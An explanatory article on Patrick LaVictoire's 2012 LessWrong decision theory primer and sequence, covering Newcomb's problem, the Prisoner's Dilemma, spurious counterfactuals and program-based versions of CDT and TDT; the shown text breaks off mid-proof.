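# The LessWrong decision theory primer of 2012 and its sequence "A Semi-Formal Analysis"

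## What the primer teaches and the problems it uses

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choices will lead to. Much of the philosophical debate of the past half-century has been over two rules, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), which agree on most ordinary choices but differ on a few unusual ones. By the early 2010s, writers on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, had proposed several replacements for both, and they argued over them so often that other readers wondered why. In March 2012 the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire, who posted there as orthonormal, answered those readers with *Decision Theories: A Less Wrong Primer*. The post, which requires almost no mathematics, explains CDT, gives two problems on which CDT agents do badly, and lists what a better theory ought to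 do.

LaVictoire defines a decision theory as an algorithm that takes in an agent's goals and knowledge of the world and returns an action or a plan. A chess program fits the definition, since it turns a board position into a move. So does the bacterium *E. coli*, which tumbles in a random new direction more often when its surroundings get worse. One commenter objected that most decision theories are not algorithms, because they define the best action without giving a workable way to compute it. That is true of the theories as philosophers state them. LaVictoire tried to fill roughly this gap in the later posts by turning the theories into programs that play games against each other.

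A utility function represents the agent's goals by giving each possible consequence a number for how much the agent wants it. An action's expected utility is the average of those numbers, with each consequence weighted by its probability if the agent takes that action. For example, an even chance of 0 or 10 has the same expected utility as a certain 5. An agent alone in the world would calculate the expected utility of every action and take the action with the highest.

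Other agents complicate a decision because what they do may depend on what they expect you to do. In such cases, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing theirs alone. But a game can have several equilibria. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road do equally well if both keep left or both keep right. LaVictoire therefore treats CDT as a class of theories that share an assumption. A CDT agent assumes that its decision is independent of everyone else's simultaneous decisions, so theirs would stay the same whatever it chose. Such an agent never picks a dominated action, meaning one that does worse than some alternative whatever the others do. If it would enjoy the zoo more than staying at home, with or without a friend, it goes to the zoo.

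Philosophers usually distinguish CDT from EDT differently, by the meaning of a consequence's probability "if the agent takes that action". *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) states both rules. An EDT agent picks the act that would be the best news, meaning the act *a* with the highest E(U | A = *a*), the average utility among cases in which agents do *a*. A CDT agent picks the act that would have the best effects, meaning the one with the highest E(U(*a*)), the average utility if an outside intervention set the act to *a* without changing its causes.

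### Newcomb's problem

The main example used against CDT is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. In LaVictoire's version, an honest alien called Omega that is very good at predicting people shows you two boxes. The clear box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Omega has already predicted your choice, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone.

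| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either column, so two-boxing dominates and a CDT agent takes both. Omega predicted this, so the agent leaves with $1,000, while an agent that follows some other theory and takes one box leaves with $1,000,000.

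The theories can disagree even when Omega is imperfect. Suppose its prediction is right 90% of the time, both for people who take one box and for people who take two. An EDT agent reasons that the opaque box is 90% likely to be full if it takes only that box, so one box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. If it takes both, the chance of a full box drops to 10%, so two boxes are worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. In general, with accuracy R, one box is worth R × $1,000,000 and two boxes are worth (1 − R) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. These are equal at R = 0.5005, so EDT recommends one box even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin flip, as long as its accuracy is above 50.05%.

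A CDT agent objects to the first step of the EDT calculation, which uses a different probability of a full box for each choice. Your choice can't fill or empty the box, so the CDT agent uses a single probability *p* in both sums. Taking one box is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is larger for every value of *p*. The agent can know that one-boxers tend to leave richer, but it regards that as a fact about whom Omega rewarded earlier, not as a reason to give up $1,000 now.

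### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A problem about an alien who predicts choices can seem like a trick, so LaVictoire turns to a game between two ordinary players, X and Y, who work on a joint project. Each can keep to the agreement (cooperate) or steer the project towards their own goal, which seriously harms the other (defect). The table gives X's payoff first.

| | Y cooperates | Y defects |
|---|---|---|
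| X cooperates | 50, 50 | 10, 70 |
| X defects | 70, 10 | 30, 30 |

By defecting, X gets 70 instead of 50 if Y cooperates, and 30 instead of 10 if Y defects. Defection therefore dominates, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, though both players would get 50 instead of 30 if they both cooperated. A CDT agent defects in a one-off game. Repeated play can be different, because a player's move may influence the partner's later moves.

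X runs into trouble when it plays a copy of itself, meaning an agent Y that has different goals but the same decision theory. X could prove that the two choices will be identical, so the only possible results are 50 each or 30 each. X still defects, because its choice does not cause Y's, and both get 30. LaVictoire compares X with an agent Z that cooperates with anyone who shares its decision theory and defects against everyone else. Against an agent that shares its decision theory, Z gets 50 where X gets 30. He claims only that Z improves on X, not that it is the best possible player.

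People's feelings about fairness interfere with their reasoning about the Prisoner's Dilemma, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had pointed out. To avoid this, LaVictoire uses a disagreement about taste. A writer and an illustrator have compromised on how a scene should look, and either can secretly change their half. If both do, the scene confuses the reader, which each of them likes less than the compromise. A commenter offered a harsher example, a price-fixing cartel, in which the rest of us don't want the players to cooperate.

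Other introductions use a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver who reads people accurately finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will give them a lift only if they will pay on reaching town. A CDT agent gains nothing by paying once it is in town, so the driver predicts that it won't pay and leaves it in the desert.

### The smoking lesion

Although EDT takes one box, LaVictoire argues briefly against adopting it. He holds that EDT is much harder to formalize than its rivals and that it fails a one-player problem called the smoking lesion.

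In the usual version of the smoking lesion problem, smoking is pleasant and harmless, but a genetic lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. In a made-up example, half the population has the lesion. Of those with it, 80% smoke and 90% get cancer; of those without it, 20% smoke and 10% get cancer. Within each group, smoking makes no difference to the cancer rate, yet 74% of all smokers get cancer, against 26% of non-smokers. A simple EDT agent abstains because it treats its own choice like anyone else's in this population, which makes smoking strong evidence that it will get cancer. A CDT agent puts its risk at 50% either way, since abstaining does not remove the lesion, and smokes because smoking is pleasant.

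Commenters doubted that EDT has to fail here. One of them asked how the lesion is supposed to work. If it acts by making people want to smoke, an agent that already knows how strong its craving is learns nothing more about the lesion from choosing to smoke, so EDT can recommend smoking. (Philosophers call this the tickle defence.) LaVictoire replied to a similar question that EDT's answer depends on which group of people the agent counts itself among, and that nobody knows how to formalize that. He added that the explanations of why EDT takes one box seem to have the same form as those of why it would forgo smoking, so a basic version of EDT should get one of the two problems wrong.

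The smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem are less alike than that. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) counts a problem as a true Newcomb problem only if nothing you know about yourself changes the odds that the prediction matches your act. Knowing your cravings can break the link between smoking and the lesion, but under Neal's condition no such knowledge breaks the link between your choice and Omega's prediction. An EDT agent could then smoke and take one box without contradicting itself, so the primer's case against EDT looks weak. The complaint about formalization is also out of date, since Sjölander's definition of EDT is exactly as formal as the one for CDT. It still applies to the question of where the agent's probabilities come from, but CDT agents need an answer to that too.

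### What a better theory should do

LaVictoire then lists five features that he wants from what he calls an advanced decision theory:

1. It should be at least as easy to formalize as CDT.
2. Its answers should be at least as good as CDT's. It should always be right in one-player games, and in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss it should find or exceed a Nash equilibrium, provided that the other player is willing and able to do the same.
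3. It should beat CDT in the Prisoner's Dilemma. That means reaching mutual cooperation with some agents with whom CDT reaches mutual defection, never cooperating with a partner that defects, and (arguably) defecting against a partner that would cooperate regardless.
4. It should take one box in Newcomb's problem.
5. It should be reasonably simple, without a pile of special rules for special cases.

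The fourth item assumes what defenders of CDT deny, so the list cannot persuade them. It works better as a specification for people who already think one-boxing is right and want a rule that recommends it while still handling other problems correctly.

LaVictoire thought three candidates met the specification, and he sketches each in a sentence that he admits is a massive oversimplification. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) treats your decision as the common cause of your action and of every valid prediction of it, and picks the decision that works out best on that model. Updateless decision theory (UDT), from the computer scientist Wei Dai, picks the policy that would be best on average for all the possible versions of you to follow. Ambient decision theory (ADT) uses a kind of diagonalization, a self-referential device from logic, to work out the consequences of different decisions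 without letting the final decision upset the prediction.

Dai explained in a comment what TDT, UDT and ADT have in common. All three treat your decision as the logical fact that the program that is you produces a certain output, and they treat whatever follows logically from that fact as the decision's consequences. In Newcomb's problem, "this program takes one box" implies both that your hand reaches for one box and that an accurate Omega predicted it would, so the million is among the consequences of one-boxing. As Dai described the differences, ADT counts only consequences that it can prove, UDT assigns probabilities to possible consequences using a "math intuition module" that nobody had specified, and TDT also draws on Judea Pearl's theory of causality. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong writer, thought the emphasis on logic was unnecessary, arguing that one could instead ask what the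 physical event of deciding implies about near-copies elsewhere. Dai replied that a program's source code gives an agent a much more convenient way to pick out its own decision than spacetime coordinates do.

LaVictoire gives three reasons why people who aren't philosophers should care about decision theory. The first is artificial intelligence. A CDT agent that can rewrite itself, and that expects to meet predictors, will see that a different decision theory would serve it better and will switch. However, the new version would only care about its influence on decisions that others make after the rewrite. When a commenter pressed him on this caveat, LaVictoire said that it seemed valid informally but that nobody understood it well yet. His second reason is the reputation of rationality. People cite the bad results of CDT as proof that rational agents cannot cooperate, but that inference fails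 if some other rule does strictly better. The third is morality. Agents with ordinary selfish wants who use a good decision theory might settle into patterns that look like basic moral rules, as cooperation emerges in the Prisoner's Dilemma. LaVictoire credits Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* and Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality for this, and calls it speculative. Nobody knew whether bargaining between such agents would end in fair splits or in mounting threats.

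### Objections and replies

A commenter called Sniffnoy argued that the primer gets the basic distinction between CDT, EDT and TDT wrong. Sniffnoy said that the difference has nothing to do with other agents, since all three theories treat other people as part of the environment. The theories differ in how they interpret "how likely each consequence is if I do this", and CDT and EDT disagree even in the smoking lesion problem, which involves no other agents. LaVictoire replied that EDT is simply wrong in that case, and that he could think of no one-player game in which CDT errs or disagrees with TDT. He also said that the theories leave open how to treat other agents. One CDT agent might assign probabilities to an opponent's moves, another might look for a Nash equilibrium, and the two would sometimes act differently. Sniffnoy's account is more accurate as a matter of definition, because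 neither of Sjölander's formulas includes other agents. LaVictoire's version is a simplification that suits the games he went on to study.

Another commenter, scmbradley, questioned whether one-boxing is right and reported the argument of James Joyce, who wrote *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). Joyce grants that you might wish you were the sort of person whom Omega expects to take one box, but he says that once the boxes are in front of you, you should take both, whatever sort of person you are. LaVictoire answered that dominance reasoning is only as good as its premise that the agents' decisions are independent. scmbradley asked which sense of independence was meant. Your choice and Omega's prediction are causally independent, since neither causes the other, but they are not probabilistically independent, since each is strong evidence of the other. LaVictoire accepted this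 as a valid way to put the difference. Most of the dispute is about whether causal independence is enough to justify the dominance argument, as two-boxers think and one-boxers deny.

One-boxers often argue that their choice makes people richer, an objection to two-boxing that philosophers call "Why ain'cha rich?" The dialogue *Newcomb University* quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed's version, that "one-boxing [will] enrich us, and two boxing will certainly not". LaVictoire considers the reply that Omega has rigged the game against CDT, and he argues that the problem is fair because the payoff depends only on which action Omega predicts, not on the process behind it. Anyone whom Omega expects to take one box finds the million there, whatever their reasons. A reader of LessWrong's *Decision Theory FAQ* gave an example of a game that would be rigged, in which Omega gives $1,000 to everyone who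 subscribes to decision theory A and nothing to anyone else. LaVictoire's answer does not rebut Joyce's argument, because a two-boxer can agree that the setup is fair and point out that the prediction has already been made.

Another complaint is that no such predictor exists. A prediction tied to the choice it predicts seemed to scmbradley to undermine itself. If Omega bets you $100 that it can predict your breakfast, you will look for something you would never normally eat. LaVictoire suggests in the primer that a 90% predictor would do, but commenters objected that if one person in ten takes one box, an Omega that always predicts two boxes is right 90% of the time, and you should take both. The accuracy has to hold separately for each choice, as it did in the calculations above. LaVictoire conceded the point and changed his wording to say only that the problem "might" look much the same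 with a 90% predictor.

Ahmed had called Newcomb's problem science fiction that no real person will ever face. Neal has since replied that the theories already disagree when the predictor is only modestly accurate, and that a predictor could reach such accuracy today by using ordinary statistical patterns in who chooses what. He thinks that people who picture such a setup concretely will see that taking both boxes is correct. He argues that near-perfect accuracy, however, would require simulating the person's thoughts, so you could not tell whether you were the real chooser or the simulated one. If you are the simulation, your choice does cause the million to appear, and CDT itself recommends taking one box.

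A commenter called gRR had made much the same argument under the primer in 2012. If the agent is equally likely to be the simulation or the real chooser, one-boxing causes an expected gain of $500,000 for the real chooser, while taking the extra box causes an expected gain of $500. LaVictoire thought the idea deserved its own post but saw two limits. The argument requires the agent to care about what the real chooser receives, and an agent that cares only about its own future experience may not. Omega might also predict without simulating anyone, for instance by proving a theorem about the agent's code. The second limit is hard to get around when the agents are programs, as they are in the rest of his sequence.

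### How philosophers judge the dispute

Philosophers have not settled Newcomb's problem, and most who specialise in it disagree with LaVictoire. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2020, and 1,785 of the 7,685 they approached completed the survey (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023). Of the 1,071 who answered the question on Newcomb's problem, 39% favoured two boxes, 31% favoured one, and 31% gave some other answer (PhilPeople, *Survey Results*). The other 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

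The gap is far wider among decision theorists. A LessWrong post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, reports that 73% of them favour two boxes and 21% favour one, though only 48 answered. The post's writer favours one box and calls the specialists "astonishingly wrong". *The philosopher's paradox*, however, counts Michael Dummett, Huw Price and Wolfgang Spohn among the respected philosophers who defend one-boxing.

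Philosophy faculty also leaned towards two-boxing when the primer appeared. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* reports that 31% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one in the 2009 survey. Those percentages cannot be compared with the 2020 ones to show a trend, because the earlier survey covered fewer departments and counted people who skipped the question.

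Sjölander suspects that the debate continues partly because neither camp says what it would mean for a decision theory to perform well. Joyce wrote that he was "convinced" CDT gets Newcomb's problem right, and Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares wrote that EDT gets it right and CDT gets it wrong. Sjölander finds no formal argument for either claim.

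## Programs that read each other's code

LaVictoire wanted to compare decision theories without arguing about aliens or unreliable memories. In *Decision Theories: A Semi-Formal Analysis, Part I*, posted later in March 2012, he describes an artificial setting, a tournament between computer programs, and asks what kind of program you should enter.

### The tournament

You submit a program, X, which plays one-on-one against other people's programs in a series of games that you don't know in advance. In each game G, X and its opponent Y separately pick an output from a list of options. Both programs can read the code of X, Y and G. The payoffs depend only on the two outputs. X may use random numbers, but it can't keep data from earlier rounds or rewrite itself.

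The organisers add some test programs that are not designed to win, such as CooperateBot, which always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a program that plays the part of Newcomb's predictor. X may also meet exact copies of itself. You collect only what the original wins, and X cannot determine whether it is the original. There are plenty of prizes, so you want the highest expected payoff per round and gain nothing by making others lose.

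One reader complained that a program without memory can't infer anything about its opponent. LaVictoire answered that a program can read its opponent's code and work out what the opponent would have done against anyone else. The lack of memory also means that no program can cooperate for the sake of later rounds.

Another reader argued that the tournament has no best program, because for any program D, someone could write an opponent that defects against D and cooperates with everyone else. The reader thought the real game was between the programmers, who should estimate which opponents they will meet and submit whatever does best against that mix. LaVictoire replied that an opponent written to punish D is not designed to maximise its own payoff, and he excluded such opponents as unfair. His analysis can therefore show only that a program does well against opponents designed to maximise their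 own payoffs and against a few simple test programs.

G starts each match by running X on three inputs: the code of G, a number telling X whether it is player 1 or player 2, and the code of Y. It runs Y in the same way, but with X's code in place of Y's. G therefore needs a copy of its own code, and X needs a copy of its own to reason about itself. Programmers do this by *quining*. The program stores a template of its code with a gap in it and fills the gap with the template itself. This produces its complete code, including the stored template, without the program having to open its own file.

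### What a program can infer

X could ignore Y's code and play its part of a Nash equilibrium, which keeps it from being the lone cooperator in a Prisoner's Dilemma. But this wastes the information in Y's code. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, X would throw each option a third of the time, even against a program that always throws Rock, when throwing Paper would be better.

LaVictoire gives X an *inference module*, a component that tries to prove statements about code, so that X can learn what Y will do without running it. A programmer can likewise prove that a sorting routine works without trying it on every list. Running Y fails when X meets its copy, because X would simulate a program that simulates X, and so on forever. The inference module could be an automated theorem prover that stops after a set time.

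No inference module can answer every question. If Y runs a copy of X's module to predict Y's own output and then outputs something else, any definite answer from the module is wrong. The halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, rests on the same argument. A good module therefore returns "true", "false" or "unknown", and its definite answers are always correct. Two programs that try to predict each other can run into the same problem even if neither is designed to thwart the other. A commenter noted that the players' goals matter. In Rock, Paper, Scissors each program gains by being unpredictable, but two programs designed to seek cooperation both gain by being easy to predict.

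### Naive Decision Theory

With these parts LaVictoire builds the most obvious candidate, which he calls Naive Decision Theory:

1. For each possible output *x*, try to prove a statement of the form "if X outputs *x*, then the payoff is *u*".
2. If this works for every output, choose the output with the largest *u*.
3. If it fails for any output, play a Nash equilibrium.

The worst case seems to be an ordinary equilibrium. But consider a one-player game that pays $1 for output *a* and $10 for output *b*. X ought to reason like this:

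1. Prove "if X outputs *a*, the payoff is $1".
2. Prove "if X outputs *b*, the payoff is $10".
3. Output *b*.

It could also reason like this:

1. Prove "X outputs *a*".
2. Prove "if X outputs *a*, the payoff is $1".
3. Prove "if X outputs *b*, the payoff is $0".
4. Output *a*.

Every statement in the bad chain is true. In logic, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. X does not output *b*, so "if X outputs *b*, the payoff is $0" is true, and it would be true with any other amount. LaVictoire calls such a statement a *spurious counterfactual*. X compares $1 with $0 and outputs *a*, which makes the first line true. The good chain is just as consistent, because there X outputs *b* and both conditionals are true. X can prove spurious counterfactuals only about outputs it rejects.

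Several readers found this baffling, because X seems to need its own output before it has chosen. The example shows that the bad chain is consistent, but not that a real program would follow it. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows when an agent would do so, in the same game with payoffs of 5 and 10. Suppose there is a proof that the agent takes the 5. Then there is also a proof that it doesn't take the 10, and hence a proof that "if it takes the 10, it gets 0". If the agent would find that proof before a proof of the true payoff, it will value the 10 at nothing and take the 5. So if the agent provably takes the 5, it does take the 5. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if S is provable, then S" also proves S, so there is an actual proof that the agent takes the 5.

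The argument works only if the agent knows the order in which it searches for proofs. Otherwise, it cannot infer from the existence of a proof that it will find that proof first. The failure is therefore not inevitable, but it can occur without a faulty prover or a hostile opponent.

### Three repairs that fail

One repair is to forbid X from proving anything of the form "X outputs *a*". But logicians can encode statements about programs as statements about whole numbers in infinitely many ways, and X might prove a harmless-looking piece of arithmetic that amounts to "X outputs *a*". No program can recognise every such encoding, so X cannot enforce the ban.

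Another hope is that X will find the genuine counterfactuals first because their proofs are simpler. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, by Vladimir Slepnev (cousin_it on LessWrong, 2012), showed that this can fail even with a valid inference module. Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem. In his example, the game pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else. The agent gets a proof from a separate search program, checks it, and takes an action if the proof shows that the action is best. The search program looks for a proof of one statement, S: "if the agent takes action 1 it gets 5, and if it takes any other action it gets at most 5".

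The second half of S holds automatically if the agent takes action 1, even though it looks false. If S has a proof, the search program will find it, the agent will accept it and take action 1, and S will be true. That reasoning is provable, so by Löb's theorem S has a proof. The agent therefore takes 5 instead of 10 after checking a valid argument. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the comments that this search program differs from a normal one only in ignoring the genuine proofs.

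A programmer could cause the same failure by accident. cousin_it imagines adding a long, pointless computation to the branch of the game that pays 10. A genuine proof that the 10 is available has to work through that computation, while the spurious proof can skip it. An agent that starts with the actions likely to have the shortest proofs might then find the spurious proof first.

The commenter gRR tried to produce the failure with an honest agent and a malicious game. The agent goes through proofs in order of length and acts on the first that shows some action to be best. Before paying out, the game searches a very long list of proofs for a proof that the agent takes action 1. If it finds one, it pays 5 for action 1 and nothing otherwise. If it doesn't, it pays 10 for action 2 and nothing otherwise. gRR argued that any proof for action 2 would have to be longer than the whole list, while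 a proof for action 1 could be short. LaVictoire's post treats the result as proved, but cousin_it questioned a step in the argument. He described a case in which the agent takes action 2 and gets nothing, where the step's premise is true and its conclusion is false. He got no answer, so the result is less secure than cousin_it's own.

Even a direct proof can lead an agent to choose badly. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a game that depends on whether Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, is consistent. Action 1 pays 10 if it is and 0 if it isn't, while action 2 pays 5 either way. The agent takes action 1 only if it can prove from the axioms that "if it takes action 1, it gets 10". Since the axioms are consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe, action 1 would pay 10. But the agent could take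 it only if the axioms proved their own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem they can do that only if they are inconsistent. The axioms therefore prove "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

In LaVictoire's last repair, X tries to prove statements of the form "if X outputs *x*, then Y outputs *y*" and then looks up the payoff, instead of proving statements about the payoff directly. He could not see how an opponent would exploit this version in a Prisoner's Dilemma. But X must be given a correct payoff table, because it cannot safely work one out from the game's code. Spurious counterfactuals about Y could still lead X to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem or to defect against itself.

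Nesov had a different remedy, which its users call "playing chicken with the universe". The agent first looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action at once. A sound prover will never produce such a proof, because the agent would make it false, so the bad chain cannot start. Benson-Tilsen proved that, for a simple class of agents that know their own search order, only this rule guarantees the best result. The rule is still strange. One commenter imagined a president who proves that he won't press the nuclear button and therefore presses it.

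### Substituting for your own output

A commenter objected that nobody who writes decision software would use Naive Decision Theory as LaVictoire defined it. Applied mathematicians, the commenter said, have limited computing time and don't make a program analyse itself. They replace the program's own output with a variable wherever it appears in a problem, try each value and keep the best. LaVictoire replied that this method is a different theory, from the same family as CDT and TDT, and that limiting computing time doesn't prevent the flaw in Naive Decision Theory, since the original example of the flaw used a prover that checked only proofs below a fixed length. By the end they disagreed mainly about the name.

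Dmytry, a commenter on cousin_it's post, also wanted to treat the output as a variable, and suggested giving the agent a tiny chance of acting at random so that it could never be certain of its own output. cousin_it saw a difficulty with this in Newcomb's problem. If the agent and the predictor's model of it draw their random numbers separately, the agent can't learn from the draws how the two are connected. If they share the same draws, the agent already knows from the problem statement where its copy is.

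LaVictoire's second post, of 6 April 2012, solves this problem by substitution. To find what the game pays for outputs *x* and *y*, X takes the code of G, puts *x* in place of X's output and *y* in place of Y's, and calculates the result. In the one-player game this gives $1 for *a* and $10 for *b*, whatever X later does. X assumes nothing about its real output, so it has no false assumption from which to prove nonsense. An analogy from the discussion is a calculator that has to add 2 and 3. Only 5 is correct if it works out 2 + 3, but if it works out what it will itself display, 42 is a consistent answer, because displaying 42 would make it correct.

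### The program for causal decision theory

This is enough to build a working version of CDT. As LaVictoire describes it, the program does the following:

1. Work out the payoff table by substituting each pair of outputs into the code of G.
2. Try to deduce Y's output from the code.
3. If this succeeds, choose the output that pays X most against it.
4. Otherwise, play a default Nash equilibrium.

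Y may well base its output on X's code, and X may take that into account when predicting Y's output. X is still a causal program, because once it has made a prediction, it holds that prediction fixed while comparing its own options.

The program plays perfectly against an opponent whose output is fixed, provided that the inference module can deduce that output. In zero-sum games, it does at least as well as it would at an equilibrium. LaVictoire claims more generally that if X gets less than it would in the Nash equilibrium that is worst for X, Y gets no more than Y would in that equilibrium, so Y cannot profit by pushing X below that level.

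The guarantee holds in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in every game. Here is a counterexample, with X's payoff first:

| | Y outputs *c* | Y outputs *d* |
|---|---|---|
| X outputs *a* | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |
| X outputs *b* | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Y does better with *d* whatever X does, and X's best reply to *d* is *b*, so the only equilibrium pays X 2 and Y 1. Suppose Y's programmer instead submits a program that always outputs *c*. X deduces this and replies with *a*, which pays X 1 and Y 3. Y gains at X's expense because X always gives its best reply to the move it predicts. LaVictoire mentions a variant of X that gives its best reply only if that pays more than its default equilibrium. This variant can hold out for a higher payoff, but it may get nothing against an opponent whose move really is fixed.

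Newcomb's problem fits into the tournament as a game between X and a predictor program P. X picks one box or two, and P picks whether to fill the opaque box. With the prizes scaled down to 100 and 1, and P earning 1 for a correct prediction, the payoffs are:

| | P fills the box | P leaves it empty |
|---|---|---|
| X takes one box | 100, 1 | 0, 0 |
| X takes both | 101, 0 | 1, 1 |

P fills the box only if it can prove that X will take one box. If X is the CDT program, it takes both boxes, either because that is the best reply to P's predicted move or, if it can't predict P, because that is its move in the only equilibrium. P therefore leaves the box empty, and X gets 1. A programmer who expects to meet P has good reason to write a program that takes one box and makes this easy to prove.

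In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the CDT program likewise defects against its copy, whether or not it can predict what the copy will do.

### CliqueBot

The simplest fix is an exception to CDT. If the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma and Y's code is identical to X's, X cooperates. Otherwise, X follows CDT. LaVictoire calls such a program a CliqueBot. It is a stricter version of the primer's agent Z, which cooperates with anyone who shares its decision theory.

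Requiring identical code is very restrictive, since two programs that differ only in the name of one variable would fail the test. LaVictoire therefore lets X cooperate if it can prove that Y is equivalent to X. Equivalence has to mean more than making the same choice in the current match. Suppose X cooperates whenever it can prove that its output will equal Y's, and Y is CooperateBot, which always cooperates. A proof that the outputs match would make X cooperate, which would make them match, so by Löb's theorem such a proof can exist. X would then cooperate and get 50, when it could safely have defected and got 70.

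CliqueBot meets the first three of the primer's requirements for a better theory, and another exception would make it take one box in Newcomb's problem. It fails the simplicity requirement because the program contains no explanation of why the exceptions are right, so it offers no guidance on other games. LaVictoire gives games with three players as an example. A commenter asked about a game in which one player can give up 1 so that the other gains 2. The CDT program in the giving role would refuse. LaVictoire replied that a CliqueBot facing its copy could give or refuse, depending on which rule its programmer had added.

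CliqueBot also misses chances to cooperate. Other programs improve on CDT and cooperate with each other, but they differ in which third parties they cooperate with. They are therefore not equivalent, and a test for equivalence cannot accept them all. LaVictoire says that CliqueBot cannot cooperate with any of them.

A later commenter described a looser test, based on a climate treaty scheme they had helped develop. Two parliaments pass laws that are identical except for one function, which sets how much each country will cut its emissions in return for a given cut by the other. Each law checks that the other has the same form. If it does, the two countries make the largest cuts that both functions allow. Otherwise, the law's own country makes no cut. The countries can offer different terms and still cooperate, but only if they have agreed on the form of the law beforehand.

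## The program for timeless decision theory and its flaw

CliqueBot cooperates with its copies only because its programmer added an exception for the Prisoner's Dilemma. In his third post, of 14 April 2012, LaVictoire looks for a general rule that leads copies to cooperate without such an exception, and presents the result as a working version of Yudkowsky's TDT.

### Imitating a constant program

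The CDT program predicts Y's move and then holds it fixed. X could instead ask how Y would treat other, simpler programs. For each possible output there is a constant program that always gives that output. LaVictoire's first attempt, which he calls Not Quite Timeless Decision Theory, does the following:

1. For each constant program, try to deduce what Y would output against it.
2. Work out what the constant program would earn.
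3. Give the same output as the constant program that earns the most.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor P can easily prove what a constant program will do. It fills the opaque box for the program that always takes one box, which earns 100, and leaves it empty for the program that always takes both, which earns 1. X therefore takes one box, and if P is good enough to follow this reasoning, it fills the box and X gets 100. Spurious counterfactuals cause no problems here, because X only proves things about matches between P and other programs.

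In the Prisoner's Dilemma, X still defects against its copy. The copy would defect against both CooperateBot and DefectBot, so CooperateBot would earn 10 against it and DefectBot would earn 30. X therefore imitates DefectBot. The copy does the same, and both get 30.

X can also take one box and get nothing, where the CDT program would have got 1. X is more complicated than a constant program, so a weak predictor P might be able to prove what the constant programs do but not what X does. X then imitates the program that always takes one box, but P leaves the box empty because it has proved nothing about X.

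### The sanity check and a wider choice of programs

To deal with weak predictors, LaVictoire adds a *sanity check*. Before X imitates a program, it tries to prove that Y's response to X itself will give X at least as much as that program would earn. If it can't, it plays its default Nash equilibrium. X now takes one box only if it can prove that P will predict this. It also can't cooperate with a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it must first prove that Y cooperates. But it still defects against a copy of itself, since DefectBot remains the most successful constant program.

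X must be able to imitate programs whose moves depend on Y's. LaVictoire therefore defines a program for every function *f* from Y's possible moves to X's. Each program predicts Y's move and applies its *f* to the prediction. If X has *n* moves and Y has *m*, there are *n*^*m* such programs, including constant programs that ignore the prediction and programs like Newcomb's predictor that act on it.

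The full program works like this:

1. For each function, try to deduce what Y would do against that function's program and what the program would earn.
2. Choose the program that earns the most.
3. Try to prove that Y's response to X will give X at least as much.
4. If this succeeds, make the move that the chosen program makes. Otherwise, play the default Nash equilibrium.

LaVictoire thinks of each function as a deal of the form "if I deduce that you're doing this, I'll do that". X looks for the best deal that Y would accept from a simple program, and keeps its side of the deal only if it can prove that Y accepts it from X too.

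In the Prisoner's Dilemma there are four functions. Two give CooperateBot and DefectBot. A third gives a program that matches the move it predicts, and the fourth gives a program that reverses it. Here is what each would earn:

| Program X could imitate | Against a copy of X | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| DefectBot | 30 | 70 | 30 |
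| Matching program | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Reversing program | 10 | 70 | 10 |

The copy cooperates with the matching program because that program will cooperate only if it predicts cooperation. The copy takes one box in Newcomb's problem for the same reason. It defects against the reversing program, which cooperates when it predicts defection and so earns only 10.

X therefore imitates the matching program when it meets its copy, and cooperates if the sanity check succeeds. It defects against CooperateBot, getting 70, and against DefectBot, getting 30. This fits Yudkowsky's account, in which a TDT agent cooperates when its opponent would take one box if the TDT agent were in Omega's role.

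A program without the sanity check would be easy to exploit. In the comments on a follow-up post, *Decision Theories, Part 3.5* (2012), LaVictoire imagines a TrustingBot that imitates the most successful program without checking how its opponent will treat TrustingBot itself. A TDT agent cooperates with the matching program, so TrustingBot cooperates with the TDT agent. The TDT agent can predict this, so it defects and gets 70, while TrustingBot gets 10.

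### Why two copies should cooperate

When X meets its copy Y, each program's sanity check looks for a proof that the other will cooperate. It might seem that neither could finish before the other. LaVictoire's answer uses Löb's theorem. Let S be "Y cooperates with X" and T be "X cooperates with Y". The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose S has a proof.
2. X's sanity check finds the proof, so X cooperates and T is true.
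3. The proof system can itself verify that S has a proof and that X therefore cooperates, so T has a proof too.
4. Y's sanity check finds the proof of T, so Y cooperates and S is true.
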